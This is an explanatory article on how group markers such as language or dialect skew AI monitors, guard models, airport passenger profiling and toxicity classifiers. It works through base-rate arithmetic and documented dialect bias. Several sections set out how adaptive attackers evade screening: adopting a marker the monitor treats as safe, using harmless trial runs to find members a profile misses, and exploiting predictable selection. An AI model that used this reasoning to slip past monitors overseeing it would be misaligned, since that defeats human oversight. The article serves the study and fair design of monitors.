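# Group Markers in AI Monitors: How Base-Rate Shortcuts Misjudge People and Help Attackers

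## How group markers enter a monitor's judgement

An AI monitor reads messages, user activity or the actions of another AI system and flags what looks dangerous. Online platforms use monitors to find abuse and fraud, companies use them to find network intruders, and AI developers use them to screen language model prompts and responses. Many monitors respond to group markers as well as content. Group markers are features such as language, dialect, name, writing style or time zone that signal who someone is rather than what they are doing.

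A group marker can correlate with harm in the data without causing it. A monitor that relies on such a marker flags too many innocent people who carry it. It also misses attackers who carry a marker it treats as safe, including those who adopt that marker on purpose. Both errors follow from basic probability theory.

### Flags, thresholds and errors

Most monitors give each case a score and flag every case that scores above a threshold. A guard model is a monitor trained to label a language model's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The hard cases for a guard model lie close to the boundary between the two. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, points out that a prompt about malware or weapons may come from someone planning harm or from a journalist, a historian or a security engineer, and that they can all use the same vocabulary.

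Two rates describe a monitor's errors. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but adds false positives, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Harmful content that the monitor misses remains visible to the people it targets. False flags bring scrutiny and delay, and *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a study of text that mixes languages, warns that this burden can fall on users who write differently from the clean English that engineers used to tune the system. *Clio* (2024) reports that when Anthropic used its analysis tool Clio to look for mistakes in its own safety classifiers, it found that they often flagged people who wanted help with a CV or a job application.

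Operators usually keep the false-positive rate very low because nearly all of their traffic is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards. An earlier version refused 0.38% of real traffic, enough to limit its use, while the newer one flags 0.05%. Some monitors cannot work at rates this low. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that reasons before it gives a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, which left almost no room for a stricter threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harm.

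### Bayes' rule and two languages

Neither error rate tells a moderator how often a flag is right. That also depends on the base rate, the share of cases in a group that are really harmful. Bayes' rule connects the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of harm before the monitor processes a message, and they come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more often it appears in harmful cases than in harmless ones. For a flag, it is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags divided by its false-positive rate. The posterior odds are the odds of harm after accounting for the evidence.

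A hypothetical platform receives 100,000 messages. Of these, 90,000 are in language A, of which 90 (0.1%) are harmful, and 10,000 are in language B, of which 100 (1%) are harmful. The platform tests each message using only content evidence, meaning what the message itself shows about harm, regardless of who sent it. In both languages, the test catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 80/2, or 40.

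In language A the prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 40 gives posterior odds of 40 to 999, so a flag is right 3.85% of the time, with 72 correct flags among about 1,870. In language B the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 40 to 99, so a flag is right 28.8% of the time, with 80 correct flags among 278. The test and the evidence are the same in both languages, but the prior odds differ by a factor of about ten, so a message in B needs about a tenth of the content evidence to look as suspicious as a message in A.

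The low figures are typical of searches for rare events. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, so few that Axelsson expected nobody to respond to the alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. A false-positive rate of 1% would send its analysts about 500 legitimate emails a day, roughly as many as there are phishing emails.

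Measurements on current systems look much the same. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check citations and estimated that, where 2% of entries are bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. More aggressive models caught at least 89% of the bad entries, but fewer than 3% of their flags would be right because they also flagged so many good ones. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a study commissioned by a software company, examined a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. For social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates someone into giving up money or access, the study's cautious lower estimate was that 8.3% of the service's flags would be right if 1% of messages were harmful, and 49.9% if 10% were.

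### Separate thresholds, and senders who switch

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, advises operators to set their thresholds using their own base rate. An operator who did this separately for each language would be stricter with B than with A.

Suppose the invented platform raises the threshold for A and lowers it for B. The monitor now catches 65% of harmful messages in A and wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless ones, while in B it catches 95% and wrongly flags 10%. Compared with the single threshold, it catches 13.5 fewer harmful messages in A on average and wrongly flags about 1,169 fewer harmless ones. In B it catches 15 more and wrongly flags 792 more. Using the marker improves both overall totals. The monitor catches 153.5 of the 190 harmful messages with about 1,619 false alarms, against 152 with about 1,996 under the single threshold.

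The gain lasts only while harmful senders keep writing in B. An adaptive attacker adopts traits that make the monitor less likely to flag them, which here means writing in A. Each harmful sender who switches from B to A has a 65% chance of being caught instead of 95%, which lowers the number of catches by 0.3 on average. The monitor's advantage over the single threshold was 1.5 catches, so once more than 5 of the 100 harmful B senders switch, it catches fewer than the single threshold would. If all 100 switch, it catches 123.5, compared with 152 under the single threshold. It also still flags 990 messages in B, all of them now harmless.

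Other thresholds would move the break-even point. An operator who noticed the switch could estimate the base rates again, but the senders could then switch again. The standard theory leaves out these reactions. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that the theory represents a population as a fixed probability distribution, which no decision can change.

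### Four ways in

A trained monitor can learn from its data to act as if it had a separate threshold for each group, even if nobody chose one. This commonly happens in four ways.

**A real difference in base rates** can bring a group marker into a monitor's judgement, as on the invented platform. Economists call the deliberate use of such a difference statistical discrimination. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of car insurers who charge men more because men have more accidents. The paper also shows that ignoring a marker can hurt the people it describes. Women commit fewer new violent crimes than men with similar criminal records, so a gender-blind risk score overstates the danger from women. Some US jurisdictions use separate tools for men and women for that reason.

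The base rate is hard to know. *ShareChat* (2025) compared three collections of chatbot conversations and reported toxicity in 2.9%, 3.08% and 6.05% of user messages. The populations evidently differ, but these figures measure how often an automated moderation tool flagged messages, not how often harm was confirmed. If a tool over-flags one language, a base rate estimated from its flags will be too high for that language, and a monitor built on that estimate will repeat the error. Even a correct base rate can warrant less than full weight. In repeated random screening, for example, the best sampling rate grows with the square root of the risk rather than the risk itself.

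**Biased labels.** A monitor learns from examples that people or other systems have labelled harmful or harmless. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe biased labels in criminal justice, where models predict arrests because nobody can observe crimes directly. Police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model of future arrests overstates the risk from the group that police arrest more. Text labels have a similar problem. The best-documented case is African American English, which labelled datasets associate with offensiveness.

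In the two-language example, this is hard to detect from the platform's own records. Suppose that harm is equally rare in both languages, at 0.1%, so that only 10 messages in B are harmful, and that the annotators know B poorly and label 0.9% of its harmless messages as harmful. That adds about 90 false labels, and the records again show 100 harmful messages in B. A monitor trained on these records will overestimate the rate of harm in B tenfold, and a test against the same labels will score that estimate as accurate.

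**Unbalanced training data** can mislead a monitor even when every label is correct. If engineers gathered harmful messages in both languages but harmless ones only in A, every B message in the training data would be harmful, and a monitor could learn to classify B messages by language alone. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite earlier work in which identity terms became false signals of toxicity because they appeared too often in abusive examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a similar risk for guard models when developers treat other languages and scripts as a disguise for harmful prompts rather than as something harmless users also write in.

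Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using such a pattern. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) explains that developers give the model examples and labels but do not specify how it should reach the answer. If the marker is easier to learn than the harm, or less noisy, the model tends to learn to rely on the marker.

An engineer can write a group marker into a monitor's rules by hand, for example by adding points to the score of any message in B or by putting a community's slang on a list of forbidden words. In 1999, Axelsson criticised commercial intrusion detectors for their ad hoc patterns, which might match new, harmless traffic. He added that widening a pattern to catch more variants of an attack also raises the risk of false alarms. Engineers often write such rules without a measured base rate to support them. One advantage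 of these rules over learned patterns is that a reviewer can read them.

Deleting the marker from the data often fails to remove its influence. Barocas and his co-authors show that many weak clues together reveal what a single one does not. Visits to Pinterest, for example, were slightly more common among women in the United States, and a full browsing history contains many clues of that type. A model can infer the deleted marker from such clues and make essentially the same decisions. With text, deleting the marker may be impossible, since the language of a message can't be separated from the message itself.

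### When a correlation is spurious

Researchers call a link between a marker and a label spurious when it holds in the data but is not what makes a case harmful. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give the statistical half of a formal definition. Write Y for the label and A for the attribute. The two are correlated in the training data when

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

In words, knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. This condition alone is too broad, because it also covers features that bear on harm, such as an explicit threat. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) adds a causal condition: the correlation is spurious if changing the feature, with the rest of the text held fixed, would not change the label. In its example, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review because reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the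 review positive, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Language is a spurious feature by the same test, because a threat written in B is still a threat when translated into A.

A spurious marker may still carry information, though published definitions differ on this point. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) describes spurious attributes as not truly predictive of the target. Steinmann and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any correlation with a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. They distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those created by data collection. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so a water background is informative about the species, even though it does not make a bird a waterbird. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of the dataset. *The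 Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) makes a similar point with the tide and the brightness of the night. Both follow the moon and neither causes the other, but the link is stable and could be useful for prediction.

The wider usage suits monitors better, because it keeps two questions apart. One is whether the marker makes a message harmful, and for a group marker the answer is no. The other is whether the marker improves a prediction on live traffic. With S for the content score, it does so when

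P(Y = harmful | S = s, A = a) ≠ P(Y = harmful | S = s)

On the original platform the marker is useful, because a flag is right 3.85% of the time in A and 28.8% in B. In the version with the careless annotators, the true base rates are equal, so a flag is equally likely to be right in both languages and the marker adds only error. Even on the original platform, the marker would add nothing if the content test separated harmful from harmless messages without mistakes.

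Statistics from the training data cannot distinguish the two versions of the platform, because their records look alike. Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful spurious correlations requires knowledge of the subject, so this case would need readers who know language B. A model does not always use a correlation in its data, so researchers also test the model itself with counterfactual pairs. The two examples in a pair either share topic and wording but differ in whether they are harmful, or share content and differ only in a group marker. Ravuru and Srivastava edited suspicious features out of texts while keeping the meaning, and measured how much the prediction changed. Of ten features that correlated with the labels in one dataset, the language model BERT relied on nine and the related model RoBERTa on six.

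### Over-flagging, under-protection and fairness

Over-flagging means flagging a group's harmless cases more often than other people's. Under-protection means missing harm more often when it appears in one group's language or style. Sabadin and colleagues argue that both come from judging harm by vocabulary and surface form. They warn against fixing only one, because raising the threshold for a dialect reduces false flags on its speakers but also lets through more abuse written in that dialect. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, the company behind the service that Tuzhykov tested, but the warning follows from how thresholds work.

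Three measures of fairness are commonly used. The first is equal false-positive rates, which means that harmless people in every group are equally likely to be flagged. The second is equal miss rates, which means that the monitor is equally likely to miss harm in every group. The third is that a flag is equally likely to be right whichever group it falls on. The invented platform satisfies different measures under its two policies.

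| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, A and B | 2% and 2% | 0.7% and 10% |
| Miss rate, A and B | 20% and 20% | 35% and 5% |
| Flags that are right, A and B | 3.85% and 28.8% | 8.5% and 8.8% |
| Harmful messages caught, of 190 | 152 | 153.5 |
| False alarms | about 1,996 | about 1,619 |
| Caught if every harmful B sender writes in A | 152 | 123.5 |

The single threshold equalises both error rates but leaves flags far less reliable in A than in B. Separate thresholds make flags almost equally reliable, but they over-flag B and miss more harm in A. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect monitor can equalise both error rates and the reliability of its flags.

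Corbett-Davies and Goel would accept the unequal error rates. They argue for treating people of similar risk alike, with one cut-off on the best available estimate of risk, which on this platform means separate thresholds on the content score. Unequal error rates are then an expected result of accurate estimates, not proof of bias. Barocas and his co-authors respond that error rates show whom the mistakes harm. With separate thresholds, a harmless writer in B is about 14 times as likely as one in A to be flagged. Publishing such a figure also gives the operator a reason to collect better data.

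The case for a single cut-off on risk also depends on the estimates staying accurate after people learn how the monitor works. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that their rule can fail when decisions change how people behave. Their examples come from lending and education, but the exception also covers harmful senders who move from B to A.

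## Airport passenger profiling and the attacker who tests it

In the late 1990s US airlines began using the Computer-Assisted Passenger Screening system, known as CAPS and later as CAPPS, which compared each traveller with a secret profile to decide who needed extra security checks. In 2002 two students at MIT argued that a terrorist group could find out which of its members the profile missed, and that airports would do better to choose passengers at random. In a later model, such testing can also discourage attackers. A third analysis found a separate fault in profiling that remains even when nobody tries to evade it.

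### How CAPS chose passengers

A White House commission recommended automated profiling in February 1997, seven months after TWA flight 800 crashed off Long Island. Investigators later concluded that the crash was not terrorism. US airlines carried more than 600 million passengers a year and had too few explosives scanners to check every bag. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed CAPS with Northwest Airlines. According to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999), all US carriers had to adopt it by the end of 1998.

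The Department of Justice (1997) described the design of CAPS in a civil rights review before its launch. CAPS used only what passengers had already told the airline about their current trip. The FAA gave each factor a score, positive if it suggested low risk and negative if it suggested high risk. The airline's reservation computer added up the scores and selected everyone below a cut-off, plus a few others at random. Check-in staff could see who had been selected, but not the score or the reason. Neither the airlines nor the government kept the scores.

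The profile left out race, national origin, religion and gender, as well as names and styles of dress, which might reveal those traits, but it made limited use of whether a passenger travelled on a foreign passport. The government kept the other factors secret. Even without race, the profile worked much like a group marker, since a fact such as how someone paid for a ticket does not show whether their suitcase contains a bomb.

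Before CAPS, airline employees applied profiles by hand, a practice that began in the 1970s. In its proposed rule *Security of Checked Baggage on Flights Within the United States* (1999), the FAA conceded that an employee's personal bias could affect this manual screening even when the profile itself was unbiased. Having a computer apply the profile would remove the employee's judgement. The FAA's reasons for adding random selection were that someone who thought they had worked out the profile would still risk a search, and that no group would be exempt.

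CAPS selected between 3% and 8% of passengers on average. The National Research Council thought it appeared effective but noted that nobody had set up a way to measure its effectiveness.

At first, selection affected only checked bags, which the airline either scanned for explosives or kept off the plane unless their owner boarded. Business Travel News' *Washington Wire* (1999) reported the FAA's view that most passengers would never know whether CAPS had selected their bags. The 9/11 Commission's *Notes* record that the system selected ten of the 19 hijackers on 11 September 2001, and that it apparently chose their leader, Mohamed Atta, at random. All of them still boarded, because the extra checks were not designed to find the small blades they carried. After the attacks, the FAA extended the extra checks to selected passengers and their hand luggage, so passengers could now see whether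 the system had chosen them.

### Learning from harmless trips

In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) built their argument on that visibility. A member of a terrorist group can take an ordinary flight, carrying nothing illegal, and notice whether security staff single them out. The trip is safe because a high-risk score alone is not grounds for arrest. The profile rarely changes, so someone CAPS does not select on several flights will probably not be selected on the next. The group can then assign the attack to that person. CAPS might select most of the group's members and still fail, because the group needs only one member whom CAPS does not select.

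In the two-language example, the harmful senders who moved from language B to language A had to change how they wrote. Here the group chooses among the people it already has, so nobody has to change anything.

The paper illustrates the loss with an airport that has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. Under random selection, an attacker always has an 8% chance of a thorough search. Under CAPS, the airport might search 6% of passengers because they fit the profile and 2% at random. A member who has learned that they don't fit the profile then has only a 2% chance of being searched thoroughly.

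Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and that the ordinary screening of everyone else catches 25%. They called these values arbitrary. If C is the chance that the profile selects the attacker, the detection rate under CAPS is

0.75 × (0.02 + C) + 0.25 × (0.98 − C) = 0.26 + 0.5C

Random selection of 8% gives 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92, or 29%. CAPS does better than that only if C is above 6%. Against an attacker whom the profile never selects, C is zero and CAPS catches 26%. (The paper describes the gap as four percentage points, but its own figures give three.)

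No real group can make endless trips, so the two students ran a simulation to see how many would be enough. They drew each passenger's risk score from a bell curve. The average score out of 100 was 50 for terrorists and 30 for the public in one version, and 70 and 20 in another meant to represent a highly tuned profile. The simulated group sent recruits on flights with 75 other passengers until one had completed a set number of trips without being selected, and then sent that recruit to attack. The students simulated 7,000 attacks for each setting. When the group required four clean trips, CAPS did worse than random selection, and by six trips the risk score was useless. Changing the curves made little difference.

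The simulation left out attackers who do not test the system. On the same curves, the weaker profile would select such an attacker about 29% of the time and the tuned one about 83%. The formula then gives detection rates of about 40% and 67% respectively, compared with 29% for random selection. CAPS therefore does three percentage points worse than random selection against a group that has tested it thoroughly, but beats it by far more against a group that hasn't. The simulated group also kept recruiting for as long as it needed to. With the tuned profile, fewer than one recruit in five would get through even the first trip without being selected.

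Whether real groups would go to this trouble is an empirical question. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite press reports that the September 11 hijackers had earlier flown on the routes they planned to attack, to check that they raised no suspicion. This is good evidence that attackers rehearse, but it doesn't show that the hijackers chose people by their CAPS results, and CAPS selected about half of them on the day of the attacks.

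The paper's most useful distinction is between testing a profile and testing a search. An attacker can test a profile without carrying a weapon, but testing whether a scanner detects bombs means bringing one and being arrested if the scanner works. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore recommended spending money on the screening that everyone goes through. If that screening caught 40% of attackers instead of 25%, random selection would catch 42.8% overall. Almost all of that gain comes from the better screening, since CAPS with the same improvement would catch 40.7% even against a group that had beaten the profile. Chakrabarti and Strauss also suggested hiding the selection, for example by scanning selected luggage in more detail out of the passenger's sight.

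### Deterrence and the quality of the search

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, thought that both sides of the debate had left things out. Supporters of profiling talked about identifying terrorists and said little about whether a search would find the weapon. Critics ignored the possibility that a discouraging test might persuade a terrorist to give up. Their model has a term for each. C is again the chance that the profile selects the attacker, and r is the share of other passengers selected at random. Ordinary screening catches the attacker with probability p₁ and the more thorough search with probability p₂. An attacker who tries to board then succeeds with probability

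(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + (C + (1 − C)r)(1 − p₂)

The attacker goes ahead only if this is at least T, the lowest chance of success that he will accept.

In the main example, a lone attacker has a 60% chance of fitting the profile. Ordinary screening catches 20% of attackers, the thorough search catches 85%, and there is no random selection. He will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. If he doesn't test the system, he estimates his chance as 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 41%, and goes ahead. If he takes a trial flight, there is a 60% chance that the system selects him, in which case he learns that his chance is only 15% and gives up. Otherwise he attacks with an 80% chance of success. Being able to test the system therefore lowers the overall chance of a successful attack from 41% to 0.4 × 0.80, or 32%.

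The result depends heavily on T. The same figures give different answers for more and less cautious attackers:

| Lowest chance of success the attacker accepts | Successful attack without a trial flight | Successful attack after a trial flight |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 41% | 41% |
| 15% to 41% | 41% | 32% |
| 41% to 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, testing increases the danger, because a successful trial flight gives the confidence to proceed to an attacker who would otherwise have stayed at home. Elsewhere, Martonosi and Barnett treat T as equally likely to lie anywhere between 25% and 75%. Under that assumption, testing in this example raises the average chance of a successful attack from about 13% to 32%. They claimed only that testing can sometimes reduce the danger, which is correct, but if their guess about T is right, most attackers fall in the range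 where testing increases it.

The number of people in the group also matters. If two members test the system and their results are independent, the chance that it passes over at least one of them is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett questioned the assumption of independence, because intelligence services may know that two suspects are connected, in which case a group gains less from sending more people. They also doubted that terrorist groups have an unlimited supply of members. Both objections are reasonable, but how far they apply varies from group to group.

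Prescreening can still help, then, when an attacker can't easily find someone whom the profile misses, or when the prospect of a search is enough to put him off. It also needs a thorough search that is much better than the ordinary one. If the two were equally good, it would make no difference whom the airport selected. When there is little random selection, the chance of stopping an attacker who tries to board is approximately

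Q = p₁ + C(p₂ − p₁)

This formula supports Chakrabarti and Strauss's advice about ordinary screening. If p₁ and p₂ both rise by one percentage point, Q also rises by one point. A one-point improvement in the profile raises Q by only p₂ − p₁ of a point, and a one-point improvement in the thorough search alone raises it by only C of a point.

With guesses of 50% for C, 20% for p₁ and 50% for p₂, Q is 35%. Raising it to 40% requires a five-point gain in ordinary screening or, for example, gains of more than eight points in the profile and five in the extra search. Deterrence adds to the benefit because some attackers would no longer try. Using their range for T, Martonosi and Barnett estimated that the five-point increase in Q would cut the chance of a successful attack from 52% to 42%.

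They described these inputs as mildly educated guesses at best. They contrasted an earlier estimate of C, between 90% and 96%, with a press report that the system had flagged six of the 19 hijackers, or 32%. The 9/11 Commission later counted ten, or 53%, which is close to their own guess. As evidence of the quality of the search, they cited undercover tests in 2003 in which screeners at 15 airports repeatedly failed to find weapons and explosives.

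An attacker who gives up on aircraft may choose another target. Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, notes that after US airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply but bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking rose proportionally more. Martonosi and Barnett acknowledged this problem but did not model it, so their figures measure the safety of aircraft, not of the public as a whole.

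### Press's square-root rule

The attackers discussed so far respond to the system. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), Press asked how well profiling works when nobody responds and the profile is perfectly accurate. He imagined a population of N people with one wrongdoer, where person i is the wrongdoer with true probability pᵢ. The authorities search one person at a time, choosing person i with probability qᵢ each time, and keep no record of whom they have searched.

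If person i is the wrongdoer, the average number of searches needed to reach them is 1/qᵢ. Averaging over everyone who might be the wrongdoer gives the expected number of searches:

E = Σ pᵢ/qᵢ

Under uniform sampling, every qᵢ is 1/N, so E = N × Σ pᵢ = N. Under proportional sampling, a person with twice the risk is searched twice as often, so qᵢ = pᵢ. Every term in the sum is then 1, and E is again N, even though the risks are known perfectly.

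The best shares minimise E while the qᵢ sum to 1. At the minimum, moving a little sampling from one person to another leaves E unchanged, so pᵢ/qᵢ² must be the same for everyone. This makes qᵢ proportional to √pᵢ, and E becomes (Σ √pᵢ)². Someone with nine times the average person's risk should be searched three times as often.

Suppose 10 people in a population of 100 each have a 5% chance of being the wrongdoer, and the other 90 share the remaining 50% equally.

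| | Uniform | Proportional | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of searches on the 10 high-risk people | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Average searches if the wrongdoer is one of the 10 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Average searches if the wrongdoer is one of the 90 | 100 | 180 | 120 |
| Average searches overall | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Proportional sampling finds a high-risk wrongdoer quickly. But in the half of cases where the wrongdoer is not high-risk, it spends half its effort repeatedly searching the same ten innocent people. The square-root rule still searches those ten more often than other people, but wastes less effort on repeat searches.

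A record of past searches would avoid the waste. Press compared his square-root rule with an "authoritarian" strategy that searches each person once, from highest risk to lowest. In the example this takes 30.5 searches on average. Searching everyone once in random order takes 50.5, which is still fewer than the square-root rule needs without a record. CAPS resembled the version without a record, since the government had promised not to keep the results, to protect privacy.

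Press also considered searches that sometimes miss the wrongdoer. If a search of person i succeeds with probability sᵢ, the best share of searches for that person is proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ), so people whose guilt is harder to detect should be searched more often. Keeping a record then helps less, because even the authoritarian strategy has to search people more than once.

Press's argument and Chakrabarti and Strauss's both count against heavy profiling, but they concern different faults, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. Hiding from passengers whether they had been selected would make the profile harder to test but would not prevent repeat searches. A record of past searches would prevent the repeats, but it could help a patient group of attackers. If the system treated people as safer once it had cleared them, each harmless trip would lower their chance of being searched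 on the next.

The square-root rule is also a doubtful fit for airports. Press minimised the number of searches before the authorities find the wrongdoer, however long that takes, but a checkpoint has a fixed number of searches before the aircraft leaves. Readers raised this objection as soon as the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised the result in *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening*. If the 100 people in the example were boarding one flight and staff could search ten of them, searching the ten with the highest risk would give a 50% chance of choosing the wrongdoer, compared with 10% for a random ten and roughly 15% under the square-root rule.

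That calculation assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that the attacker does not react. Once a group knows that staff always search the same ten people, it can send someone else, and the chance that staff search the attacker falls to zero. Profiling therefore works best on a single flight against an attacker who knows nothing about it. Press's result weakens the case for profiling when searches are repeated, and Chakrabarti and Strauss's result weakens it when attackers can learn.

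### Random selection in practice

Random selection is simple in these models but hard to carry out at real checkpoints. Kantor and Roberts (2025), in *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues*, interviewed and surveyed people who run security at stadiums and arenas. Most of the experts thought it important to pick some bags at random for an added check, and most thought it feasible, but only 17% had ever done it. Some directors worried that they could not defend a random method if an attacker got through.

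Many venues that say they select people at random actually stop every seventh or tenth person. This method is easy to run and to explain to visitors, but staff may depart from the count by skipping someone who looks obviously harmless and stopping someone else. One security director said that the method had led to "unintentional profiling". Some venues also change the interval according to the kind of crowd they expect. Staff who choose people spontaneously do no better, because people in repetitive jobs fall into habits and their choices may reflect their own biases. The FAA had feared the same problem with airline employees who applied profiles by hand.

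Attackers can also exploit a fixed interval. Anyone who watches the queue can learn the pattern, and a small group can then arrange for the system to select a member who is carrying nothing. Unlike a group testing CAPS, it doesn't need weeks of flights to do this. Another director described a scheme in which a supervisor lit a signal over randomly chosen lanes, but eventually just lit them in order. Kantor and Roberts told their survey respondents that a predictable extra check on 30% of people adds very little, whereas a random one adds about 30% of the benefit of checking everyone. They favour letting a machine choose, such as a metal detector that raises an alarm at random.

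Random selection can also miss people. A US federal agency recommends that employers recheck a random tenth of their staff each year, and it assumes that this will cover everyone within ten years. But each person has a 90% chance of being missed each year, so about 35% of the staff (0.9¹⁰) would go unchecked for the whole decade. This happens because the sampling keeps no record of who has already been checked, as in Press's model. Kantor and Roberts doubt that Press's conclusion applies to venues, because someone who was harmless at the last event may be dangerous at the next, which makes a repeat search less wasteful.

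They see more promise in mixing two levels of screening. In their hypothetical example, a sensitive method finds 95% of weapons and takes 10 seconds per person, while a quicker one finds 75% and takes 6 seconds. The venue has an average of 8 seconds per person. Most venues would use the quick method for everyone. Randomly assigning half the visitors to each method also meets the limit, and it reduces the share of missed weapons from 25% to 15%. Visitors must not be able to choose their lane, because an attacker could join the faster one, where screeners still miss 25% of weapons.

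## Toxicity classifiers and African American English

US officials chose the factors in the CAPS profile, but toxicity classifiers, the monitors that score online posts for abuse, acquired a similar profile without anyone choosing it. In 2019 two research groups found that classifiers trained on widely used data were far more likely to flag posts in African American English (AAE). AAE is a set of dialects common among Black Americans, although many of them don't use it and some other people do. One group's classifiers also missed more abuse written in the English typical of white Americans. Platforms have since begun to replace such classifiers with language models, but tests published in 2026 still find both kinds of error.

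### Two studies from 2019

Most English toxicity datasets at the time consisted of tweets, often labeled by paid crowd workers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two such datasets. Workers had sorted about 25,000 tweets in the smaller one into hate speech, offensive language and neither, and about 100,000 in the larger one into hateful, abusive, spam and none. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect with a model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data to identify which words are typical of which groups. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller dataset and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

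They then trained a neural classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets it had not seen. Among tweets that the workers had not called offensive, the classifier from the smaller dataset labelled 46.3% of AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned tweets. The classifier from the larger dataset wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets. Overall accuracy hid this disparity, since the classifier from the smaller dataset was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. This is probably because the workers had called so many AAE tweets offensive that the classifier could score well by doing the same.

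These false-positive rates are calculated as if the workers' labels were correct. If the workers labeled harmless AAE tweets offensive and the classifier flagged them too, the true false-positive rate for AAE is higher.

The bias carried over to other tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the classifier trained on the smaller dataset gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Among tweets by survey participants who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. The smaller gap makes sense, since African Americans do not write every tweet in AAE.

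In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a basic word-counting classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They then applied all five classifiers to tweets by people who mostly wrote in either black-aligned or white-aligned language.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
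|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem, 2016 | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson and co-authors, 2017 | Crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| | | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Golbeck and co-authors, 2017 | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta and co-authors, 2018 | Crowd workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
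| | | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |

The classifiers applied a negative label significantly more often to black-aligned tweets in nine of eleven comparisons. The only significant difference in the other direction was for racism in the Waseem and Hovy data, where both rates were below 0.5%. Careless crowd workers can't fully explain these results, because the classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists also labeled black-aligned tweets sexist about twice as often.

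Nobody had checked the tweets behind the table for abuse, so its figures, unlike the 46.3% above, are not false-positive rates. The black-aligned tweets might have contained more abuse. Davidson and colleagues thought this unlikely for racist abuse, which often targets African Americans, and they made a partial check by comparing only tweets that shared a particular word. One such word was the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously and which appeared 15 times as often in the black-aligned tweets. Among tweets with this word, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on the 2017 Davidson dataset labeled 57.8% of the black-aligned ones as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, one gap grew, with the Founta classifier labeling 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and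 2.7% of white-aligned ones as hate speech.

Differences in word use therefore explain part of the disparity, but these two words cannot explain most of it. Together they appeared in at most 4% of black-aligned tweets, while the 2017 Davidson classifier labelled about 22% of all black-aligned tweets offensive or hateful. Other vocabulary or other features of the dialect must account for the rest.

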